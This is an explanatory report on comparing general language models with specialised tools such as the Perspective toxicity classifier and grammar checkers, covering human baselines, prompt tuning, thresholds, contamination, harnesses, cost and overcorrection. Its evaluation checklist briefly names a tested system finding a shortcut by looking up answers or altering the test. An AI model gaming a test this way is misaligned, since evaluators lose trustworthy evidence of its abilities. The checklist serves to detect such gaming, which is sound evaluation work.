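Human baselines are often poor. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found samples that were small or chosen for convenience, people and models answering different sets of questions, and missing margins of error. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, lists disclosures that would suit any subject. Developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI system's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

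The resources people are allowed to use can change what the comparison means. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited 424 online workers with experience of assessing AI models. They disabled copying and pasting, and discarded the data of anyone who failed an attention check. The workers could search the internet and use AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI alone. This group is a sensible reference for how people now work, but a system that outscores it has beaten people who could use AI, and its percentile among unaided people would probably be different.

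Researchers also have to decide when they have tested enough people. *PICon* (2026), a test of how consistently chatbots play an invented person, recruited human participants in five waves, reaching totals of 20, 30, 41, 53 and 63. Recruitment stopped because the human averages had stabilised and no wave had changed them significantly. This is better than choosing an arbitrary number in advance, but each wave added only about ten people to the existing pool, so a significant change was unlikely. Participants also recruited one another, and the results from such a sample can be stable without being representative, as the paper acknowledges. Top percentiles also need a much larger sample than averages do before they stabilise.

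### Training, prompts and thresholds

A toxicity classifier has been trained for its task, while a language model usually hasn't been trained specifically for it. A buyer shouldn't try to remove this difference, because the training is part of the product. But the evaluator should report it and avoid testing the classifier on comments from the collection it learned from. If the same annotators labelled the training and test comments, the classifier will have learned their labelling habits as well as the meaning of toxicity. To address this, the evaluator can take the test comments from a new source, or fine-tune the language model on the same labelled comments and report its results with and without the extra training.

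*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, separates how systems produce their answers from how evaluators score them. Scoring should be the same for every system. Prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that doesn't suit a model gives weak evidence of its ability. To measure performance in ordinary use, evaluators should use the kind of instruction a typical user would write. If they tune a general model's prompt, they should spend similar effort on the specialised tool's settings.

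Tuning creates a risk of fitting the prompt to the test. The International Network recommends dividing the items into three sets that don't overlap: two to five items for informal experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test. Evaluators shouldn't look at the final set while they tune. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and far fewer items are enough for tuning when the collection is large. OpenAI followed the same principle with GPT-4, designing its test procedure on one set of exams and reporting results on others.

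Repeating a test doesn't make up for a bad prompt. Jo and Wilson write a model's result on item *i* roughly as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \varepsilon_i$$

where *θ*ᵢ is the model's true ability on the item and *ε*ᵢ is random error. The other terms are shifts caused by the wording of the item (*x*ᵢ), the model's settings (*h*) and the context, such as standing instructions (*c*). If an evaluator runs the same prompt a hundred times, the random error averages out but the shifts remain. Running several natural wordings once each is therefore more useful than running one wording many times. The size of the shifts varies. Martínez found that GPT-4 did significantly better on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, but that its temperature, a setting for how random the output is, made no significant difference.

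Thresholds need the same care, because they can change which system looks better. In the example of 100 comments, the classifier had 75% precision and 60% recall at a threshold of 0.8, and 60% precision and 90% recall at 0.5. Suppose a language model, asked for a plain yes or no, flags 20 comments and 15 of them are toxic. Its precision and recall are both 75%. At that precision, the classifier's recall is only 60%, so the language model finds more of the toxic comments. An evaluator who set the classifier's threshold at 0.5 and compared only recall would conclude that the classifier is better, by 90% to 75%, and overlook its lower precision. The evaluator should choose thresholds on the tuning set, and then compare recall at the same precision or publish results for several thresholds.

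### One attempt or several

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the number of attempts affects the score. If a model answers an item correctly 95% of the time, it has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of being right in all of five attempts and an almost 100% chance of being right at least once. An evaluator who lets a system keep the best of several attempts should let people do the same.

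Google DeepMind's new test measures consistency directly. It has 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*) and checks whether models can answer simple everyday questions correctly every time rather than just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). This is closer to what a forum owner or an office needs from a tool that will do the same job thousands of times.

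### Test items seen in training

Specialised tools, as well as language models, may have been trained on the test items, since their developers often use the same public collections that researchers use for testing. Private test items are the best protection against this. Defense One (2026) reports that NIST now runs a voluntary programme in which developers' models process blind data that isn't meant for training. The programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

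A model that scores higher on public test items than on private ones may have seen the public items before. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public set of ARC-AGI-3's interactive puzzles and 7.78% on a set with restricted access. This gap doesn't prove that the model had seen the public puzzles, because the restricted ones may be harder. Human results on both sets would help to separate the two explanations.

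### Product, version, cost and speed

People usually use a model inside a product that adds standing instructions, tools and a harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. The harness can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. Zeng and colleagues reached 95.35% on the public puzzles with the same model and a harness that made it write each game's rules as a program and test them.

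If a game's score was below 80, Zeng and colleagues also reran it with that harness at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. ARC-AGI-3 measures people on their first exposure to each game, so the comparison with them isn't quite equal.

Version and date matter because companies change their services, sometimes without notice, as happened with Perspective API. The same model can also behave differently at two providers if one compresses it or limits how much text it can read. The International Network tells evaluators to record the version, the provider and all settings, and to check a few early results against published scores. A large unexplained difference may mean the provider is serving a degraded copy.

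Evaluators should report cost next to the score. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots the two against each other. A better result doesn't always cost more. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 for $26,000 with the standard harness, and 99.9% for $19,000 with the harness that preserved its reasoning. For classifying millions of comments a day, a cheaper specialised classifier may be the right choice even if a language model is slightly more accurate.

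Evaluators should also report speed separately. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Jo and Wilson warn against interpreting a system's response time like a student's, because it often depends on hardware, network delays and how many requests the provider processes together. The amount of computation a model uses per item may be more informative. If people have a time limit, the evaluator should state it and show how the systems would have done within it.

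### When a general system calls a narrow tool

A chatbot asked to correct an essay could send it to a grammar checker and return the result. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their products work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and a test of the model alone wouldn't represent what users get. They add that the human brain also has specialised parts, and nobody subtracts the contribution of those parts from a person's score.

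Burnell and colleagues also see drawbacks to counting tools. A model would become more intelligent whenever somebody built a better harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests memory if the system must answer from what it knows, but only the ability to search if it can look up the answer. At the very least, they say, people should have the same tools as the system.

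For a comparison with a specialised tool there is a further problem. If the chatbot passes every essay to the grammar checker, the test compares the checker with itself. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| System | Essay score |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 71 |
| Language model that may call the grammar checker | 81 |
| Grammar checker alone | 82 |

A user who already has the chatbot gains almost nothing by opening the grammar checker separately, so 81 is the relevant figure for that user. But ten of those points came from the checker, so the score doesn't show that the language model itself has nearly caught up with the checker at grammar. Evaluators should report both results and list the tools the system called. The same applies to breadth. If a system reaches the standard on 12 of 20 tasks alone and on 15 with tools, it can do 15 tasks for its users, but three of them depend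 on tools that a company could withdraw. When evaluators compare a model directly with a narrow tool, the model shouldn't have access to that tool.

### Checklist

| Failure | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The human group is weaker than the claim implies | The percentile falls sharply when only people who do the job count |
| Too few people took the test | The interval crosses the threshold of a level |
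| The test is too easy at the top | Many people tie with the system at the maximum score |
| People and system took different tests | The number of items, the time limit or the permitted tools don't match |
| People let AI answer for them | Several participants give nearly identical wording |
| The evaluator tuned the prompt on the test items | The score drops on items that nobody used for tuning |
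| The prompt happens to suit one system | The ranking changes when the evaluator rewords the instruction |
| The threshold favours one system | The ranking changes when both have the same precision |
| The tool trained on data from the same source | Its lead disappears on items from a new source |
| The system saw the items in training | It does much worse on private or reworded items of similar difficulty |
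| One system had more attempts | Its score drops when only the first attempt counts |
| The provider served a changed or degraded model | The result differs from published scores by more than the margin of error |
| The system found a shortcut | The logs show it looking up the answers or altering the test |
| Refusals or formatting errors counted as inability | The failed answers include refusals, or correct content in the wrong format |
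| A hidden tool did the work | The score falls when the evaluator switches tools off |

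## Comparing toxicity classifiers with general models

Jigsaw's Perspective API, which was trained on human-labelled comments to score toxicity, is the natural narrow tool to compare with language models. But Jigsaw stopped accepting new users in February 2026, so the most thorough recent comparison had to use a substitute. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested two of Anthropic's Claude models against Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data Jigsaw published.

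### One comparison from start to finish

An evaluator first has to define toxicity. Jigsaw's public definition covers comments that are both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that its annotators could apply the label if only one was true, so Perspective was trained on a broader definition than the one its users read. Yue and Vance reduced the risk of such a mismatch by giving the language models the same wording the human raters had used.

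The comments came from Civil Comments, an archive of discussions under news articles. Crowd workers, usually four per comment, had rated each one as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic, without seeing the comment it replied to. Yue and Vance counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had rated it toxic or very toxic. By this rule, 7.6% of their 1.25 million comments were toxic.

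Claude Haiku 5.5 was prompted to choose one of the same four options and answer with a single letter. It labelled 22.3% of the comments toxic, almost three times as many as the raters did.

For the score, Yue and Vance used Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Haiku agreed with the raters on about 80% of the comments. Two labellers who flagged 22.3% and 7.6% of them at random would already agree on 73.5%, because most comments are harmless. Haiku's kappa is therefore

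$$\kappa = \frac{0.800 - 0.735}{1 - 0.735} \approx 0.25$$

Detoxify produces a score, so it is easy to set a threshold at which it flags as many comments as the raters did. Yue and Vance did the same with Claude by asking it to rate each comment's toxicity from 0 to 100 and flagging the highest-rated comments.

| Labeller | Comments flagged | Toxic comments found | Harmless comments flagged | κ |
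|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own judgement | 22.3% | 65.1% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, own judgement | 27.1% | 74.5% | 23.2% | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, at the raters' rate | 7.5% | 36.6% | 5.2% | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, at the raters' rate | 7.5% | 38.2% | 5.0% | 0.33 |
| Detoxify, at the raters' rate | 7.6% | 54.2% | 3.8% | 0.50 |
| One human rater | 10.0% | 59.5% | 6.5% | 0.43 |

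When both flag about the same number of comments, Detoxify finds 54% of the toxic ones and Sonnet finds 38%. The Sonnet rows and both rows for Claude at the raters' rate come from a sample of about 60,000 comments, but this gap is much too large to be explained by sampling. Someone who let Sonnet use its own judgement about what to flag, and looked only at the share of toxic comments found, would have concluded that Sonnet was better.

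Detoxify had an advantage because the labels it learned from probably followed similar annotation rules. A version also trained on Civil Comments labels reached a kappa of 0.71, which shows how much it helps to learn the raters' habits.

Yue and Vance also found that the language models were more likely to flag harmless comments as toxic if they contained second-person words such as "you", a fault that the overall kappa does not show. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". It flagged 12% of the harmless comments that contained no second-person words and 51% of those that contained four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. People say "you" more often deep in a thread, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising as a discussion goes on, while the raters' labels show a slight fall.

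### Tests that included Perspective

*Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) defines toxicity as hate speech, abusive language or sexual harassment. Six students labelled 11,498 texts, and the researchers kept 982 for the final test. They chose Perspective's threshold of 0.20 using a separate set. BERT and RoBERTa are small language models that they fine-tuned on about 10,000 of the students' labels. The last row of the table below is a calculation for comparison.

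| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 79% | 76% | 82% | 0.79 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 79% | 77% | 79% | 0.78 |
| o4-mini | 78% | 71% | 90% | 0.79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 72% | 83% | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 70% | 85% | 0.77 |
| Perspective | 50% | 48% | 77% | 0.59 |
| Program that flags everything | 47% | 47% | 100% | 0.64 |

With 982 texts, each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, so BERT's two-point lead over Claude is weak evidence that BERT is better. Perspective was no more accurate than a coin toss, and its F1 was lower than a program would get by flagging every text.

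Nearly two thirds of the texts concerned a social group, which may be part of the reason. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces such errors to the training data, where most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labelled toxic.

A test in two languages gave Perspective somewhat better results. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, studied discussions of otome games, romance games that mostly women play. Two annotators who had played these games for over six years labelled 4,308 posts from Weibo, which is mostly in Chinese, and Reddit, which is mostly in English. They did not count swearing or strong complaints about a game as toxic unless the post also attacked someone. These are the F1 scores:

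| System | Weibo | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| COLD, a Chinese classifier | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The best language models score much higher than Perspective, even though the researchers chose Perspective's thresholds using the test posts themselves, which inflates its scores. The language models also had an advantage, since their prompt included five examples. GPT-4o did far worse than its smaller version because it flagged too few posts. On Reddit, it found only 10% of the toxic ones. Fewer than a hundred of the Reddit posts were toxic, so the Reddit scores are quite uncertain.

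OpenAI's service is a dedicated moderation model with its own list of categories, such as hate and self-harm. Its score is low partly because that list differs from the annotators' definition. Performance also varies by language. Perspective officially supports 18 languages, but Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

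All the language models in these two tests date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their rankings are out of date, even though the otome paper appeared in September 2026. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on newer models. It tested eight language models on 766 Reddit posts about AI, using Perspective's definition of toxicity with extra rules for borderline cases. GPT-5.4-mini did best, with 73% precision, 79% recall and an F1 of 0.76. GPT-5-mini found 98% of the toxic posts, but half of the posts it flagged were not toxic.

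They didn't test Perspective, and their F1 scores aren't comparable with the otome results because the posts were different. None of these studies ran Perspective and a 2026 model on the same comments. Today's general models are plausibly better than Perspective, but the evidence is indirect.

### When the raters disagree

A low score can mean that a tool is bad at its task or that it is doing a slightly different one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, provide an extreme case. They asked 66 Chinese participants aged 13 to 21 to label statements that adults had judged harmless. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.7, agreed with the participants on only 44% of the statements.

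Perspective's low score of 44% is roughly what one would expect from a tool that had learned adults' judgements well. A perfect imitation of an adult would have flagged none of the test statements. The results of one fine-tuned model imply that the young people found about 57% of those statements toxic, so the imitation would have scored about 43%.

An evaluator can separate the two explanations by having the raters label some comments twice, once under the tool's own definition and once under the forum's. If the tool does well on the first set of labels and badly on the second, its definition is the problem. A forum owner would still have good reason to reject the tool, but a researcher shouldn't conclude that it can't recognise toxicity.

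Raters given the same definition of toxicity still judge comments differently. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) found that raters who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic, with other factors held constant. Raters who regularly saw other people targeted by toxic comments had 0.78 times the odds, perhaps because people get used to such comments.

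Context also changes toxicity judgements. Yue and Vance report that the original raters called 7.2% of one set of replies toxic, while raters who could see the comment being answered called only 1.2% toxic. Like the original raters, Perspective scores each text on its own.

Disagreement among raters also limits how high a score can reasonably go. In the study of Reddit posts about AI, the kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 on the more contentious communities. GPT-5.4-mini's kappa with the final labels was 0.72, which falls within that range. The comparison is rough because the three raters discussed their disagreements before settling the final labels, but it suggests that the model agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another.

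### Treating each rater as a competitor

A human percentile requires scores for individual people. The evaluator can get these by leaving out one rater at a time and scoring both that rater and the systems against the majority view of the other raters. If the rater were included in the majority, they would be scored partly against their own vote.

Suppose six people label the same comments. The invented figures below are kappas with the majority of the other five.

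| Rater left out | Rater | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| E | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| F | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| **Raters beaten** | | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The classifier is at the 50th percentile of this group, which is just enough for a "Competent" rating. Jigsaw's classifier received that rating in 2023 without such a test. The language model is at the 83rd percentile, but it beat rater B by only 0.01. If it had narrowly lost to rater B, it would have dropped to the 67th percentile, so a real test needs many more raters.

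Most collections don't allow this calculation because each person labels different comments. Yue and Vance instead drew one rater at random for each comment, which produced the last row of their results above. A typical rater's kappa was 0.43, so Detoxify did better than a typical rater and both Claude models did worse. The comparison slightly favours the programs because they were scored against an answer key that included every rater's vote, which made it a little more reliable.

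These percentiles reward agreement with the majority. Rater F may be careless, or may be the only one of the six who recognises a coded insult. If groups of raters disagree systematically, the evaluator should calculate a percentile against each group's answer key.

### Reading a new policy

A general model's main advantage, as the film spoiler example showed, is that a forum can write its own rules. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues told their models that criticism of AI companies is not toxic unless it becomes rude or insulting. On its support forum, Discourse recommends a language-model feature to Perspective's users, saying that the feature can adapt to each community's peculiarities.

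Li and colleagues measured how much a better description of the task helps. GPT-4o agreed with the young raters on 61.0% of the statements when the prompt gave only the task, and on 63.4% when it also mentioned that the audience was young. Adding details such as the rater's age and gender and who had made the statement raised agreement to 67.7%. For the Chinese model Qwen2.5, the figures were 54.0%, 59.7% and 65.8%. Fine-tuning still helped more in the best case, with GLM-4, another Chinese model, reaching 73.2%.

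Giving models more information doesn't always help. Atil and colleagues found no benefit from telling them which social group a text was about. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that sets of example posts brought little or no improvement over the best written policies.

Models can also be given a policy and still apply it poorly. *GMP* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which posts break several rules at once and the rules change. Google's mid-sized Gemma 3 27B reached an average F1 of only 0.58 on one of the benchmark's two tasks. GPT-5 was near the top on both but cost much more.

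Some dedicated moderation models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, also accept a policy in the prompt. They are still narrow systems, but a forum can adjust them without retraining. Hartmann and colleagues note that whoever writes the prompt now decides what toxicity means, and that people rarely keep careful records of prompt versions. This drawback applies equally to general models.

### Cost and speed per comment

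Perspective is free and typically responds in a tenth of a second. Its replacements vary enormously in price.

For *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, Joh, Li and Hemsley (2025) paid $20.52 to have Gemma 3 4B, a small general model, rate about 4.65 million posts on X. In their preliminary test, an OpenAI model agreed slightly better with human ratings (a correlation of 0.77 against 0.72), but it would have cost nearly ten times as much.

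*BELLS-O* (2026) measured the speed of dedicated moderation models on rented processors. The smallest, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, took 190 milliseconds to process a single prompt and 2 milliseconds per prompt when it processed 512 together. The table converts these figures to the cost of a million comments. The estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the prices in *BELLS-O* and assumes 200 tokens of input and 5 of output per comment.

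| System | Cost per million comments |
|---|---|
| Perspective; OpenAI's moderation service | Free |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, in batches | about $0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | about $4.40 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, one comment at a time | about $126 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about $225 |

A system's size and whether comments can wait to be processed in batches affect cost more than whether the system is specialised or general. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. At these prices, the same traffic would cost about $400 a day with Qwen3Guard in batches and over $110,000 a day with Claude Haiku 4.5. A small forum with a thousand comments a day would pay about 23 cents a day for Haiku and could reasonably ignore the difference.

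Longer prompts can make general models much slower. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Google's Gemma 4 took 0.95 seconds per post with a short instruction, but 14.74 seconds when the prompt contained examples chosen for each post. *GMP* suggests that cheaper models can handle most routine posts, so a site could reserve an expensive model for difficult ones.

### What the closure means for research

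Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says that demand for a standalone tool has fallen and that it wants to work on new challenges as AI capabilities evolve. Jigsaw will not help users move to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers in which Perspective was used or studied. Researchers tested it against other classifiers in 83 of the papers, used it to measure toxicity in online discussions in 50, to evaluate language models in 61 and to filter the models' training data in 29. Many of these researchers used its toxicity score to measure something else, such as hate speech or political incivility. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 for incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. However, it outperformed academic hate speech classifiers in realistic tests.

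Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without always telling its users. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another toxicity benchmark, although their outputs had not changed.

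Hartmann and colleagues also describe a circular use of Perspective. Some developers removed texts that Perspective flagged from a model's training data, then used Perspective to check how toxic the model was. If Perspective wrongly flagged texts in a dialect, the training data would contain less of that dialect, and the dialect's absence from the model's output would then improve the model's toxicity score.

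A published archive preserves Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a basis for comparison. Researchers can run a new model on those texts in 2027 and compare its answers with Perspective's, but they won't be able to get a Perspective score for any text outside the archive.

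## Comparing grammar checkers with general models

A faulty sentence often has several good corrections, so grammar checkers are harder to score than toxicity classifiers. This difficulty also tends to lower general models' scores, because they change more words.

### Matching edits

The usual test uses sentences written by language learners. An expert corrects them, and the differences between the original and corrected versions become the reference edits. The tested system corrects the same sentences, and a program extracts its edits in the same way and counts how many match the expert's.

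*The MultiGEC-2025 Shared Task on Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction at NLP4CALL* (Masciolini, Caines and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from a learner's letter to a sick friend. The letter includes "how many weeks are you in the bed?" and "I wish you will well soon". The reference correction has four edits: delete "the", insert "be" before "well", change "wish" to "hope", and add a comma elsewhere. An imaginary system makes the first two edits and also changes "You got relief" to "You got some relief". Two of its three edits match the reference, so its precision is 2/3. It makes two of the four reference edits, so its recall is 1/2. Adding "some" counts as a mistake, although most readers would probably think it an improvement.

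The main metric is F0.5, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25PR}{0.25P + R}$$

The imaginary system scores 0.625. Researchers prefer F0.5 to F1 because they think a wrong correction does a learner more harm than a missed error. This choice can decide which system wins, as two invented systems show:

| | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar checker | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
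| Language model | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The checker scores higher than the language model on F0.5 but lower on F1. F0.5 is the more sensible metric for a beginner who accepts every suggestion. An experienced writer can quickly reject bad suggestions and may care more about recall.

### The main tests

The essays in CoNLL-2014 come from 25 students at the National University of Singapore, who each wrote about genetic testing and about social media. The essays contain 1,312 sentences. Two native English speakers supplied the standard reference edits, and for each sentence the scoring program uses whichever reference gives the system the higher score.

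BEA-2019 has 4,477 test sentences by writers with a wider range of ability than those in CoNLL-2014, including native speakers. Its organisers keep the reference edits private, so developers have to submit their corrections to a website for scoring. The CoNLL-2014 reference edits are public and may be in language models' training data. The same system usually scores several points higher on BEA-2019, so scores from the two tests aren't interchangeable.

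MultiGEC-2025 covers twelve European languages and uses whole texts instead of single sentences. It has one track for minimal corrections and another for more fluent rewriting. The winner of both was a version of Google's Gemma 2 that its developer had fine-tuned for correction. The organisers compared the entries with Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, which they gave an instruction and one example. These are some of the F0.5 scores for minimal correction, out of 100:

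| Language | Fine-tuned Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 80.3 | 44.7 |
| German | 67.8 | 52.7 |
| English | 59.6 | 41.6 |
| Russian | 52.2 | 34.7 |
| Icelandic | 21.1 | 8.2 |

The fine-tuned model led in all twelve languages, but it was never compared with a strong general model because the rules prohibited entering the data into commercial language models. The differences between languages are also hard to interpret. For example, the Icelandic texts include master's theses and have only fluency-edited references. Breaking the results down by type of error is difficult too. *METC* (2026), which proposes a single error classifier for many languages, reports that most of the twelve text collections still lack a published tool for classifying errors.

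*M-GATE* (2026) includes a simpler task in several languages, in which a model only has to decide whether a sentence contains an error. Of 53 language models, 29 did no better than chance. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *M-GATE* used sentences selected because they fooled models, so these scores are weak evidence of how models perform on ordinary text, but they show that strong general models can still miss errors that linguists recognise.

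### ChatGPT, Grammarly and GECToR in 2023

*ChatGPT or Grammarly?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of a commercial checker with a general model. It tests ChatGPT, Grammarly and the tagging system GECToR on 100 sentences from CoNLL-2014. The F1 column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR | 71.2 | 38.4 | 60.8 | 49.9 |
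| Grammarly | 67.3 | 51.1 | 63.3 | 58.1 |
| ChatGPT | 51.2 | 62.8 | 53.1 | 56.4 |

Grammarly scores highest on both F0.5 and F1. ChatGPT scores well below GECToR on F0.5 but well above it on F1. The conditions slightly favoured Grammarly, because Wu and colleagues ran it repeatedly until it found no more errors, but gave ChatGPT a single prompt, chosen after a few trials.

Two people then examined the corrections of 20 sentences. ChatGPT missed 3 errors, compared with 14 for Grammarly and 13 for GECToR. But it also made 30 changes that went beyond the reference, while Grammarly made one and GECToR none. When Wu and colleagues ran Grammarly on the other systems' output, GECToR's recall rose by 16.5 points and ChatGPT's by only 0.8, apparently because ChatGPT had left few errors that Grammarly could find.

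*Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also found that ChatGPT detected errors well and wrote fluently but changed too much. ChatGPT was weak on errors that span several sentences, such as a shift of tense from one sentence to the next.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The gap has since nearly closed, at least for general models with carefully written prompts. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested models from the first months of 2026 with three kinds of prompt. The plain instruction asked the model to fix all grammatical and spelling errors. The detailed prompt told it to change as little as possible, listed 25 categories of error and gave eight worked examples. For the third prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed revisions one at a time, with some guidance from the researchers, and they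 kept a revision only if it raised the score on a development set. These are the F0.5 scores on CoNLL-2014:

| Model | Plain instruction | Detailed prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 65.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.8 | 66.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.3 | 62.6 | 67.1 |

With the last two prompts, the models also received 15 sentences at a time instead of one. Karpo and Chernodub had introduced batching to save money, but found that it made models edit less. Gemini left 34% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time and 51% when it received 120 at once. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a model processing many sentences has less attention left for stylistic changes, but they didn't test this.

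On CoNLL-2014, the best fine-tuned single model, a version of the small Mistral 7B, scores 70.3, three points more than Gemini. On BEA-2019, the highest score from a fine-tuned model is 78.7, and Gemini scored 78.3 with the optimised prompt. Karpo and Chernodub ran each configuration only once, so the 0.4-point difference could easily be chance. The model that scored 78.7 is a version of Gemma 2. Its developers gradually raised the share of error-free sentences in its training data, which teaches a model to leave correct text unchanged.

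These results are strong evidence that a general model can match a specialised corrector on the corrector's own test, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary user would get, because few people write prompts that list 25 categories of error. An evaluator who tried only the plain instruction would have found Gemini 22 points behind the best fine-tuned model on CoNLL-2014. The optimised prompts may also fit BEA-2019 too closely, since the development set came from it and Claude's score on CoNLL-2014 fell slightly with them.

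Much smaller systems remain competitive. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) trained a version of GECToR with 0.4 billion parameters. It scored 73.9 on BEA-2019, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with the detailed prompt (73.3).

A breakdown by error type is more informative than any of these totals. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, raised its F0.5 on the BEA-2019 development set from 45.9 to 66.0. The fine-tuned model corrected 96% of spelling errors and 82% of missing articles and similar words, but only 41% of wrongly chosen nouns. A fine-tuned Llama had almost the same strengths and weaknesses. Choosing the right noun requires guessing what the writer meant, and experts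 are most likely to disagree on that choice.

None of these newer studies tested a commercial checker. Grammarly has changed a great deal since 2023, so its score from that year can't be compared with Gemini's from 2026.

### Overcorrection

Researchers call it overcorrection when a system rewrites text that was already grammatical. Goto and colleagues give the example of a learner's sentence about students who can't get away from the beach "when the semester start". Llama 3.1 correctly changed "start" to "starts", but it also contracted "can not", replaced the British spelling "travelling" with the American one, and added irrelevant text at the end. The irrelevant text is a fault. The contraction and the spelling change are harmless, but they lower precision as much as a real mistake would.

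Whether a system loses points for rewriting depends on the test. Goto and colleagues compared small fine-tuned correctors with general models on three English tests. CWEB-G contains few errors, BEA-2019 contains more, and JFLEG also rewards fluent rewriting. Grammarly's *Paving the way for human level sentence corrections* reports that four people corrected every JFLEG sentence and that about 30% of the corrections included changes for fluency. The JFLEG scores below use GLEU, which compares short sequences of words instead of edits.

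| System | CWEB-G (F0.5) | BEA-2019 (F0.5) | JFLEG (GLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR, 0.4 billion parameters | 46.9 | 73.9 | 58.9 |
| T5, fine-tuned, 0.8 billion parameters | 45.4 | 73.4 | 59.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, one answer | 33.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, majority vote | 42.7 | 64.0 | 62.8 |

The general model is far behind on the first two tests and ahead on the third. In the last row, Goto and colleagues had Gemma correct each sentence eight times and kept only the edits that appeared in enough answers. Real errors tend to get the same correction every time, while stylistic changes vary, so this filter removes many unnecessary edits. It requires eight times as many answers and helps least where fluent rewriting is welcome.

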